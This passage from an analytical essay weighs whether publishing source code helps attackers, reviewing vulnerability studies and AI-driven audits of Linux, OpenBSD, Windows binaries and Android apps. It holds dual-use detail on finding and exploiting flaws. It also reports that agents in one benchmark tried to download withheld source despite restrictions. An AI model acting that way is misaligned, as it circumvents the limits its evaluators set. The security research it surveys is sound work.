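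*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of this kind, covering 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open projects. Flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average, but about two in Chromium, the browser on which Google bases Chrome, and about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The arrival of fuzzers did not significantly shorten the life of memory errors. This is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it seems, because researchers can date only the flaws that somebody has found, and a tool that finds very old flaws raises the average age.

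*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) compared how soon flaws were found in open and closed software, using 700 releases of 38 popular packages, 13 of them open. The median time from release to the first publicly reported flaw with a working exploit was 115 days for open releases and 98 for closed ones. In 62% of all releases, the first flaw took longer to appear than the second did after it, which would be surprising if the easiest flaws were found first. Clark and colleagues infer that bug hunters have to learn their way around a program, and that this familiarity matters more than access to its source. Consistent with this, the first flaw appeared sooner in releases that reused a lot of old code.

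The 115-day figure does not rule out that source code helps attackers. In Anderson's model, the wait is the same for open and closed programs, even though source code makes each flaw easier to find. New versions of the open packages also came out much more often, so 13 projects accounted for about three-quarters of the releases, many of which presumably differed little from the one before.

### Whether attackers prefer open code

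Sam Ransbotham of Boston College matched two years of intrusion detection logs, with 400 million alerts from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks, to known vulnerabilities that he had classed as open or closed source. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, attempts to exploit open-source flaws began about three days sooner and spread about 50% more widely than attempts on closed-source ones.

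This result is the most favourable to secrecy in the older record. Xakep (2010) noted that Ransbotham himself did not call open source less secure, and others criticised his data. Aitel, who ran a company that wrote exploits, thought that a single widely exploited bug in the blogging software WordPress could skew the study (*Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, 2010). He also pointed out that Microsoft releases its patches in one monthly batch. An attacker needs only one flaw from the batch to break into unpatched Windows machines, so most of Microsoft's flaws would look unattacked even if its customers were no safer. Open projects release fixes one at a time, which gives attackers a reason to exploit each flaw.

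Aitel's remaining complaint, that the study ignored zero-days, matters most here. The 50% is the closest figure in this record to an estimate of n, the increase in attackers' effort when a publisher opens its code. But n concerns the hours attackers spend looking for unknown flaws, while Ransbotham measured the use of flaws that were already public. He also found that attacks came sooner and spread further once a detection signature existed for a flaw, and he suggested that attackers were working backwards from the signatures. Some of what he recorded may therefore result from publishing information about flaws, which closed vendors also do.

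### Whether more people make code safer

Raymond's claim implies that a file many people have worked on should be safer. In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) tested whether that holds without limit or whether too many developers can make a program less secure. Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives fuller data. He counted how many developers had changed each file of a Linux kernel in the 16 months before its release, then recorded which files later needed a security fix. About 3% of all files did, compared with 44% of files that nine or more developers had changed. The same pattern appeared in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic.

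The 44% applies to only about 60 files, which included less than a tenth of the kernel's vulnerable files. The cause is also uncertain. Vulnerable files had been changed 14 times on average and the others four times, so the vulnerable files may be the busiest parts of the kernel, where more people write code and more of them make mistakes. Meneely counted people who changed the code, while Raymond's argument is mainly about people who test and read it.

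A study of Chromium comes closer to that. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* covers 159,254 code reviews, in which developers check one another's changes before accepting them. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to turn out vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Perhaps developers ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky. But files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had already taken part in reviews of security fixes. If this result holds generally, the number of people who could read a program is a poor guide to m, the increase in effective testing from publication, because few of them know what a vulnerability looks like.

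### Heartbleed, Log4Shell, xz and the closed devices

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been publicly available for about two years, in a library that protected much of the web's traffic. InternetNews' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, as saying of this and similar cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

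Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source library that Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker who could get a server to log specially written text could make it fetch and run the attacker's code. Thousands of products contained the library, including closed commercial ones, and many companies had to search for weeks to learn which of theirs did. Because closed products can contain open components and their flaws, the division between open and closed programs is less clean than it appears in tables like Schryen's.

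A contributor using the name Jia Tan deliberately planted the flaw in xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, hiding a backdoor in it after spending more than two years earning the trust of its overworked maintainer. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz before most distributions had shipped the altered version in a stable release. Nobody who read the code had raised the alarm, and Freund was only investigating slow logins, though defenders of openness can say that an outsider was able to trace the problem to its source. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where a reader would have looked. The project's willingness to accept help from strangers had also given the attacker a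 way in.

Firewalls and remote-access gateways, the devices that stand between a company's network and the Internet, run mostly closed software. Attackers without the source still found enough flaws in them to do serious damage. *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, cites Verizon's 2025 data breach report as showing that exploitation of such flaws rose eight-fold in one year. In the median case, attackers were already exploiting a flaw on the day it became public, while owners took 30 days to patch it. The article attributes this to code that outsiders could not inspect. That may be part of it, but attackers have other reasons to pick these devices, since anyone on the Internet can reach them and their owners can't install monitoring software on them.

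### Why counts of vulnerabilities can't settle the question

Much of the public argument has nonetheless relied on counts of vulnerabilities. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) reported that disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source packages had grown by 98% while the number of packages grew by about 25%, and called this a deteriorating security posture. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) asked two of the researchers to defend that description. It is hard to defend because the same figures would appear if code quality had stayed the same and more people had searched for flaws. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 could also reflect either worse code or more searching.

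A count of discovered vulnerabilities can make the safer program look worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find and fix 20 of one program's 1,000 vulnerabilities and 60 of another's 200. The second program's count is three times as high, but it has 140 vulnerabilities left and the first has 980. Similarly, the count for OpenSSL would have made the library look worse just as it was improving after Heartbleed, when it finally received money and attention. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, the code had become much less complex, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

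Open and closed software also differ in how flaws are reported. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own closed product can fix it in the next update without telling anyone. Alexopoulos and colleagues write that such silent patching is more common in proprietary software. *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security* makes the general point that flaws in closed software exist whether or not outsiders can see them. Open projects also patch silently. Ozment and Schechter started their study of OpenBSD with version 2.3 partly because its developers had earlier repaired numerous flaws without announcing them. But changes to an open project stay public, so a determined researcher can find these fixes later.

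Even what counts as one vulnerability varies. One entry in the public database covers the same flaw, a missing check, in several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers, though developers had introduced it in five separate changes over eight years. Ozment and Schechter counted a bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one vulnerability because they couldn't date its parts. A vendor that bundles its fixes will therefore appear to have fewer flaws than one that lists them separately.

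Even with better counting, open and closed programs would be hard to compare because nobody assigns them to be open or closed at random. Publishers often choose for the competitive reasons that Swire described, and the two groups differ in money, age, customers and the attackers they attract before secrecy has any effect. Anderson proposed following a program that split into an open and a closed version, but none of the comparisons above does this.

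## How cheap has automated auditing become, and what does it find?

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Contestants built systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026). A count of the flaws a tool finds in a real program doesn't show how many it missed, so the organisers planted flaws themselves.

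For the August 2025 final of DARPA's challenge, the organisers put 70 new flaws into 54 million lines of code. DARPA staff said afterwards that the seven finalists together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), and that a patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's official results gave 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The 86% and 68% fit a total of 63 instead of 70, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives 63 as the number of challenges in the final.

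The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Maintainers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the C flaws on their own.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending in the final as $359,000, with $82,000 spent on language models and the rest on other computing. A successful task could be a demonstrated flaw, a patch, a verdict on an existing bug report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, though an ordinary buyer wouldn't pay seven teams to search the same code. Neither figure seems to include the cost of developing the systems. Axios reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI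 each gave contestants more than $1 million in model credits for that work.

The price soon fell. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability*, a November 2026 review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, cites a June 2026 report of reproducing the competition's top results for $600 with generally available models.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of use. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind, was already searching ordinary software. In November 2024 Google announced that it had found a memory error in SQLite, a database built into many apps. Big Sleep's developers had it start from flaws programmers had already fixed and look for similar mistakes elsewhere, according to *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Its output has been small but reliable.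 Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2026 maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws on its public list.

A model without an agent's tools produced far more false reports. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found an unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code in 2025 using OpenAI's plain o3 interface, with no means of running the code. According to De Wachter and colleagues, he had to pick it out from about 50 false reports for every true one.

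Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues ran it and two earlier Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The earlier models each caused between 250 and 275 crashes. Mythos Preview caused about 600, and in ten cases it gained complete control of the program. More than nine in ten of its runs caused no crash.

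They also tried it on OpenBSD, which is heavily audited. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts network connections. It arose from two small mistakes, one normally harmless and the other normally unreachable. The 1,000 runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Suppose each run costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw. A buyer with $50 would almost certainly find nothing, and $20,000 would buy only a 63% chance of success.

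Several hundred auditing runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000. They turned up a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had executed five million times, according to Anthropic. The error appears only when a video frame is divided into far more pieces than any normal video uses, so random test files are unlikely to trigger it. A reader of the code can notice the problem by checking what it assumes about the number of pieces. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

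### The largest results since

The number of software flaws OpenAI reported rose quickly during 2026. In June The Hacker News (2026) listed 24 working exploits from the company's security programme that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, along with 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD. By August, according to The Hacker News, the company had reported more than 400 flaws of this kind in the kernel, or core, of an operating system it did not name.

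OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a single automated audit of the Linux kernel. Scout and analyst agents searched for flaws, and later stages confirmed them, assessed whether an attacker could use them and wrote patches. The system identified 1,724 flaws and used 948 of them to take control of a test machine, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). As with Copy Fail, an attacker would need some access to the machine first. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves more than 600 that apparently nobody had discussed in public.

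In the public CVE list, the main register of known vulnerabilities, Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records that named an AI system as the finder in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. Even in 2026 these were under 3% of all records, but most records don't name any tool, so the true share is probably higher. The AI-credited flaws were about as likely to be rated critical or high as other flaws from the same issuers. Where the researchers could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025.

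### What an audit costs

Developers charge for models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists prices for this security model of $12.50 per million tokens of input and $75 per million of output. An agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step, so its owner pays for the same text many times, though OpenAI charges only a tenth of the usual price for text it has stored. At these rates, $20, the average price of one of Anthropic's OpenBSD runs, would buy 1.6 million tokens of new input or about 270,000 of output.

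Most of that money goes to runs that find nothing. Confirming each suspected flaw costs extra, and someone then has to read the reports of confirmed flaws.

OpenAI published an exact bill of $1,213,430 for its Linux run and counted only flaws that its system had shown to work, which makes the run a good case for working out a cost per confirmed flaw. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports $1,280 per flaw, which is the bill divided by 948, but the cost depends on which flaws one counts.

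| Audit | Spending | Flaws counted | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, seven teams | $359,000 | 72 planted and real | about $5,000 |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | a few hundred dollars |
| OpenAI on Linux, all flaws identified | $1,213,430 | 1,724 | $704 |
| OpenAI on Linux, attack shown to work | $1,213,430 | 948 | $1,280 |
| OpenAI on Linux, not already under discussion | $1,213,430 | about 632 | about $1,920 |

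I would not rank the systems by the last column, because a crash in OpenBSD and full control of a Linux machine are different achievements.

The bill for the Linux run also covers only model use. If a specialist who costs $150 an hour needed four hours to check each report (both figures are invented), each check would cost $600. Checking would then add about $630 to the cost of finding a real flaw if 95% of reports were true, but $12,000 if only 5% were. When searching is this cheap, the accuracy of the reports can affect the total cost more than the price of the model does.

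If OpenAI's system found flaws at a steady rate, an attacker using it could have spent about $1,280 to find one and stopped there, while a defender who wanted all 948 would have had to spend the full $1.2 million. Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian shows the same imbalance between attacker and defender.

Large vendors can easily afford such sums, but many volunteer projects can't. Aas (2026), who works on making Internet software safer, guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He expects most of the others to become extremely vulnerable, partly because of the cost of models and a lack of developer time.

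The price of finding a flaw should keep falling. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that, two years after a given level of AI performance first appears, its price is falling 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, a flaw that cost $1,280 to find would cost about $270 to find a year later.

### Small and open-weight models

Within days of the Mythos announcement, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE showed that small and open-weight models could often recognise the same flaws when given the vulnerable function on its own. He concluded that the advantage lay in the system around the model, often called the harness, but his test left out a large part of the task, which is finding that function in a large program. In a later test that De Wachter and colleagues describe, open-weight models on one consumer graphics card found the target flaw, but they also produced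 so many false reports that it was hard to pick out until the tester added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the code.

De Wachter and colleagues took the idea further with Intern-Decision-4B, a model small enough for a gaming PC. It only scores the possible answers to a fixed question, such as whether a function handles untrusted data, and writes no text. They first tested it on functions with known flaws. Given one vulnerable and one harmless function, it scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It barely distinguished vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. In 71 such pairs, it scored the vulnerable version higher 30 times, the repaired version higher 25 times, and both the same 16 times.

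They therefore used the model only to decide what to read first. Conventional programs searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects for suspicious code, such as a function missing a check that programmers had added to a similar one. The model ranked the results, and stronger AI agents and people examined those near the top. The campaign confirmed 187 memory errors. The search ran on three desktop machines with list prices of $4,000 to $7,000 each.

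The small model's contribution is less clear. In a test on 75 publicly known flaws, the harness ranked 16 among the first 25 functions to read in their projects, while a random ordering of the same lists would have put about 11 there. Most of the misses happened before the model ran, because the conventional programs had flagged only 29 of the 75. De Wachter and colleagues didn't record what the stronger agents and human reviewers cost, so the cost of the 187 findings can't be compared with that of OpenAI's 948.

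Larger open-weight models come much closer to the restricted ones. Lbath and colleagues report that 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's findings were true when it searched a codebase in live use, running in a published harness. In Anthropic's own comparison, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later.

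The strongest models still seem to have an advantage in code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. Lbath and colleagues found that only restricted systems reached expert accuracy on such code. De Wachter and colleagues found nothing in the mature, heavily fuzzed projects they searched and had the most success in widely used software that few people had fuzzed. A small model may therefore be enough to attack a neglected library, while attacking a well-tested browser or kernel takes a better one.

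### How accurate the reports are

In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, were valid, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained of many worthless AI submissions. By October 2026 he was describing a high volume of good ones. The encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97% of the reports it received in 2026. These figures don't measure the change over time fairly, because anyone could send reports to curl, whereas wolfSSL was taking part in an Anthropic programme. But Aas saw the same change across open-source projects, where a language model's report went from probably being worthless in 2025 to probably describing a real bug in 2026.

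Outside reviewers have confirmed most of the automated findings they checked. Security firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they had assessed by May 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. Another firm judged that 96% of the reports from Aikido Attack, an agent sold to the public, were real. In mid-2025, companies that pay for bug reports judged 72% of the agent XBOW's 886 closed reports genuine.

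Severity is harder to agree on. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these reviews to more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. However, the contractors were working for Anthropic, and a maintainer who knows how people use a program may rate a flaw differently. Stenberg sees mostly low and medium flaws in the reports curl receives, and Aas says that models still commonly misjudge severity or whether an attacker could exploit a bug.

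Outsiders also could not check most of the Mythos findings when Anthropic announced them, because over 99% were still unpatched and so kept secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove it had held them at the time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and judged it a step up from earlier ones, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute used security puzzles and simulated attacks, so its result supports the claim about the model's skill but not the claimed number of flaws in real software.

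### What the audits miss

Nearly all these accuracy figures measure the share of reported flaws that were real. Lbath and colleagues chose that measure because nobody knows how many flaws a system overlooks in real software. An agent that reported one obvious bug and missed a hundred others would score 100%. The 77% from the AI Cyber Challenge does account for missed flaws, but it covers only planted ones and combines the results of seven teams.

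Published results also lean heavily towards memory errors in open code. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these partly because critical software is often written in C and C++, and partly because their team knew this kind of flaw best. De Wachter and colleagues did not search for logic errors or faulty permissions. When they tried their method on smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain, all 61 leads were false, because real flaws there depend on how several functions work together. XBOW tests websites, where memory errors are rare, so its record suggests that agents can find other kinds of flaw.

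Some flaws depend on facts that aren't in the code. A function may look dangerous even though the people who build the program always switch it off, or look safe even though one company has exposed it to the Internet by mistake. De Wachter and colleagues attribute some of their false leads to build settings and values fixed during set-up. Lbath and colleagues exclude network configuration from their review because there is no comparable way to check whether findings about it are correct. An outside auditor with the complete source may therefore know less about the risk than an administrator who runs the program but has never read its code.

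## How much protection does hiding source code still give?

On 14 April 2026 the online scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code after publishing it for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its co-founder Pumfleet compared open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He wrote that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI scan an entire public codebase. He also complained that the AI scanners on the market each found different flaws, so Cal.com couldn't tell when it had found them all.

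Discourse, whose open-source forum software runs more than 22,000 online communities, replied that it would stay open. It argued that AI also finds flaws in binaries and running services, and that closing a program mainly reduces the number of defenders who can inspect it. In the condition m > λ × n, Cal.com is assuming that λ is high, while Discourse is assuming that λ is low and m is high.

Discourse's security scans show that audits have become cheap, but they don't show that defenders need outsiders to do them. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that Discourse's own staff had found in multi-day scans with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The scans go through hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that answer users' requests, one at a time. For each suspected flaw, an agent must write a test that demonstrates it on a working copy of the forum. A full scan would cost about $2,000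 at list prices, or about $50 through a $200-a-month subscription. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside auditors. A closed vendor could run the same scans on its private code.

Hundreds of outside developers have sent Discourse security patches over 13 years. This is better evidence for a high m, although Discourse doesn't report how many flaws they found. Discourse has also paused cash rewards for outside bug hunters, because AI has led to so many findings that the company can no longer judge the rewards fairly.

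Discourse suspects that security is a convenient explanation for a business decision. A rival can copy open code and sell a hosted version at half the price, users object publicly to decisions they dislike, and investors ask why the company gives its product away. Discourse offers no evidence that these pressures influenced Cal.com, and it has built its own business on open code. Even if Cal.com had commercial motives, it could still be right about security.

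Cal.com also released a version of its code for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, under an open licence. Comparing the later security records of the open and closed versions, which share an ancestor, would come close to the experiment that Anderson proposed, but any difference would be hard to attribute to secrecy. The two versions didn't begin with the same bugs. Pumfleet says that the production code had "significantly diverged" by the time of the release, with major rewrites of how it logs users in and handles their data, where a flaw would do most harm. The versions also attract different attackers, since the hosted service holds the data of many customers and a hobbyist's copy holds very little.

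After the split, Cal.com can hide only the code it never published. Attackers can still read any code the service shares with Cal.diy, and anyone who copied the old public repository still has it.

A week before Cal.com's announcement, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* listed the main unknowns about AI and security, starting with how well AI would find flaws in closed commercial software. Schneier expected that AI would soon be able to find them with only a copy of the shipped product.

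### Rebuilding code from a binary

A compiler keeps what the computer needs to run a program but discards most of what helps a person understand it, including comments, variable names and the definitions of data structures. To make the program faster, it may also copy one function into another, write out a loop as a series of separate steps, or delete code that has no effect. Many different source programs could produce the same binary, so nobody can recover the original with certainty.

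Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released in 2019, use fixed rules to reconstruct what they can of the source code. They translate the machine code into instructions, trace how data and control pass between them, and write the result in a form resembling the programming language C. This pseudocode mostly preserves what the program does, but it is hard to read. For example, a variable the programmer called "buffer size" may appear as a number of bytes past some address.

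A language model can rewrite this pseudocode, or the raw instructions, with sensible names and a clearer structure, which it guesses from how the program uses each value. Some systems then compile the model's version, compare it with the original binary and send the differences back to the model to correct. However, the model may write clean, plausible code that behaves slightly differently from the original.

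Another survey titled *SoK*, by Kohli and colleagues, tested such systems on 45,000 samples in 2026. The best system at recovering working code compiled its own output and corrected it. Aggressive compiler optimisation made recovery worse. Removing symbols, the function and variable names that a binary may carry, mainly made the result harder to read. Models did much worse at recovering programs written in languages other than C.

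Reconstructing source code from machine instructions is, on its own, a weak basis for finding flaws. In *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained one model to rebuild C functions from machine instructions and another to classify functions as vulnerable or safe. The rebuilt text was about 56% similar to the original. On a test set in which 3% of functions were vulnerable, the classifier scored 0.61 out of 1. Calling every function safe would score about 0.49.

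Agents do better because they don't need a faithful copy of the source. They test each guess on the running program, just as they do when auditing source code, so misreading a function usually results in only a failed test.

A flaw in a Windows printing service shows how much an agent has to work out from decompiled code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) prints the decompiled function, which frees an old block of memory, reserves a new one, stores its address in a shared location and copies data into the block. If two requests arrive at once, one can free the block just before the other writes to it. The decompiled code identifies the shared location only by its position inside an object. The agent must notice that several requests use this location, that no lock protects it, and that Windows lets the service handle requests simultaneously. It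 learns the last fact from the service's registration, not from the function. Source code would have given the shared location a name but would not have supplied the other facts.

Lee and colleagues built an agent for this work, called SLYP, and tested it on 20 Windows components containing 64 vulnerable functions. SLYP found all 64. Two general programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found 61 and 49, and the best conventional analyser found at most 35. SLYP also produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases, while the general agents produced none until the researchers gave them the same debugging tools. Across the project, the researchers reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft and received $203,000 in rewards.

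### The Windows kernel

The largest test of AI on closed binaries comes from some of the same researchers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents twelve Windows kernel components and no hint of where flaws might be. Microsoft doesn't publish the source of Windows, so the models probably hadn't seen it in training, apart from leaked copies of old versions. Each agent worked on one component for about a day, with a disassembler, a debugger and a Windows machine it could crash any number of times, but no Internet access. A separate system then replayed every reported crash on fresh machines.

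In 204 of these searches, which cost $53,500 in model use, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows nine months newer. Most were not severe. Of the 146, 82 could only crash the machine, 43 could leak information, and 21 might let an attacker run code or gain privileges. The results below are from the main comparison, in which seven models each had the same number of output tokens. They include flaws that Microsoft had fixed by the end of the nine months.

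| Model | Weights | Flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | $23 |

The open-weight models found far fewer flaws than the best closed ones, but an attacker who needs only one flaw may care more about the last column. At Microsoft's reward rates, DeepSeek's 19 flaws were worth more than Grok's 25, and cost a twentieth as much to find. The models also tended to find different flaws. Of the 70 flaws from this comparison that remained unfixed, only 16 appeared in more than one model's reports. This small overlap supports Pumfleet's complaint about scanners.

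The best model, GPT-6 Sol, did not seem to be running out of flaws to find. It found 51 in its first million tokens per component, 22 in its second and 43 in its third.

Kim and colleagues then took away some of Sol's tools. Sol found 37% fewer flaws without symbols. Without the disassembler server, which supplied readable code, it found 67% fewer, although it could still view raw instructions in the debugger. The team repeated each condition only once per component, and removing symbols reduced the number of flaws found only in the code that reads disks and files. Microsoft publishes symbols for Windows, but many other vendors don't publish theirs, so their products may be harder targets than Windows for the same agent.

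These losses show that readable code matters, but they don't measure λ, because Kim and colleagues had no Windows source to give a comparison group. With the source code, Sol might have found twice as many flaws, or hardly any more. Together, the agents found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed over the following nine months, and the missing source could be one reason.

Reading the code doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though. Between them, the models traced flaws to 154 functions, and each model had read between 47% and 89% of those functions. GLM 5.3 read 113 of them and reported flaws in 13. It had usually read the faulty code but either didn't recognise the flaw or couldn't use it to crash the machine. Source code would have helped more with recognising flaws than with causing crashes.

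### The same program with and without its source

To measure what secrecy adds, researchers have to give agents the same program with and without its source code. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 Android apps, including the home-automation app Home Assistant and the learning app Moodle. Five agents attacked each app from another app on the victim's phone and, where the app had a server, from an ordinary user's account on that server. In half the tests, the agents received only the app's installation file, which the researchers had obfuscated to make it harder to read, and in the other half they also received the source code. An agent had two hours to submit one working attack, and the researchers ran every test twice.

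The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 tests (28.8%) without source code and 41 (32.8%) with it. Both Claude agents did equally well either way.

A difference of five tests is small for a sample of 13 apps, and the two groups differed in more than source code. The agents with source also had unrestricted Internet access and an unobfuscated app, and both advantages would exaggerate the value of source. The number of distinct flaws is less favorable to Discourse's position. The agents found 17 flaws with source and 12 without, and they found seven of the 17 only when they had source.

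The models' training may bias the results in the opposite direction. All 13 apps are open source, so the models may have been trained on their code, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Some agents clearly recognized that the code was public. In 15 of the 61 successful runs without source, the agent tried to download it, but the researchers' network restrictions blocked every attempt. Withholding the source hinders an agent less if its model was trained on that source than if the source had always been secret. Secrecy could therefore protect a closed app more than the 28.8% and 32.8% suggest.

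*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) includes a smaller comparison on 20 known memory errors in open-source C and C++ programs. Claude Code found five errors when given the source and a set of auditing instructions, and five when given only binaries and instructions written for them. The two sets of five had only two errors in common, both in an image library called giflib. With the source and no special instructions, Claude Code found seven.

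Veritas, a system built for this type of error, found 18 of the 20 from binaries alone. A conventional program first traces how outside data travels through the binary to a dangerous operation. A language model then analyses only the functions along that path, and a group of agents runs the program to check the model's findings. Zheng and colleagues designed both the system and the test, and they compiled the programs without optimisation, which made the binaries easier to read than most commercial ones. Still, the result suggests that a better method can matter more than access to source code.

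One of Claude Code's misses shows why. The program it was auditing reserves memory for a list and then fills it. Claude Code saw that the size of the reserved space and the length of the list both came from the same number, and concluded that they must match. It ignored a step, plainly visible in the source, that multiplies the number by eight to get the size in bytes. If the number is large enough, the result exceeds what the computer can store and wraps round to a small one, so the program reserves too little memory.

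### Why a ratio of success rates is not λ

λ is a ratio of search times, so dividing the two success rates (32.8% / 28.8% = 1.14) doesn't give it directly. If all the apps were equally hard and an agent had the same chance of success in every minute, these rates would imply a λ of about 1.17. Real programs vary much more in difficulty, and a time limit can then hide a large λ completely.

Suppose that 30 of 100 programs contain a flaw that takes one minute to find with source and ten minutes without it, while the flaws in the other 70 take thousands of hours either way. In a two-hour test, agents will succeed on about 30 programs with or without the source, even though the flaws they find take ten times as long to find without it (λ = 10).

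The number of distinct flaws can't be converted directly into λ either. Under the K/t law, each doubling of search time adds about the same number of new flaws. If a doubling adds five flaws, the five extra flaws that Zhang and colleagues' agents found with source correspond to one doubling, so λ is 2. If a doubling adds only one flaw, they correspond to five doublings, so λ is 32.

λ concerns only the search for the flaw, but success in that test also required building a working attack. Source code may do little to speed up that step, which brings the two success rates closer together.

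A direct measure of the protection would compare how long an agent takes to find the same number of flaws with and without the source. Kim and colleagues didn't make this comparison for source, but their results allow it for symbols. With symbols, Sol averaged 46 flaws after a million tokens per component. Without them, it needed two million to reach 44. Removing symbols therefore roughly doubled the work, although it reduced the number of finds at the same budget by only 37%.

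Removing the disassembler server had a larger effect. Sol found 23 flaws in two million tokens without the server. If it found flaws at a steady rate, it would have found that many in about half a million tokens with the server, so removing it increased the work about fourfold. Sol also took longer to find its first flaw. The median was 160,000 tokens with both aids, 274,000 without symbols and 651,000 without the server. The last figure understates the difficulty because it leaves out the six of twelve components in which Sol found no flaws.

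### Services that nobody can download

Cal.com's customers use its service through a browser, so an attacker has no server binary to decompile. Discourse points out that much of a web application still reaches the user. The browser receives the code that draws the pages and checks user input, and this code shows which requests the server accepts. An attacker can read it and send the server requests that the normal pages never would.

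An outsider doesn't see the server-side code that checks permissions and builds database queries, and may not learn that some functions exist. For example, anyone with the source can find an old, unlinked admin page in seconds, while an outsider has to guess its address.

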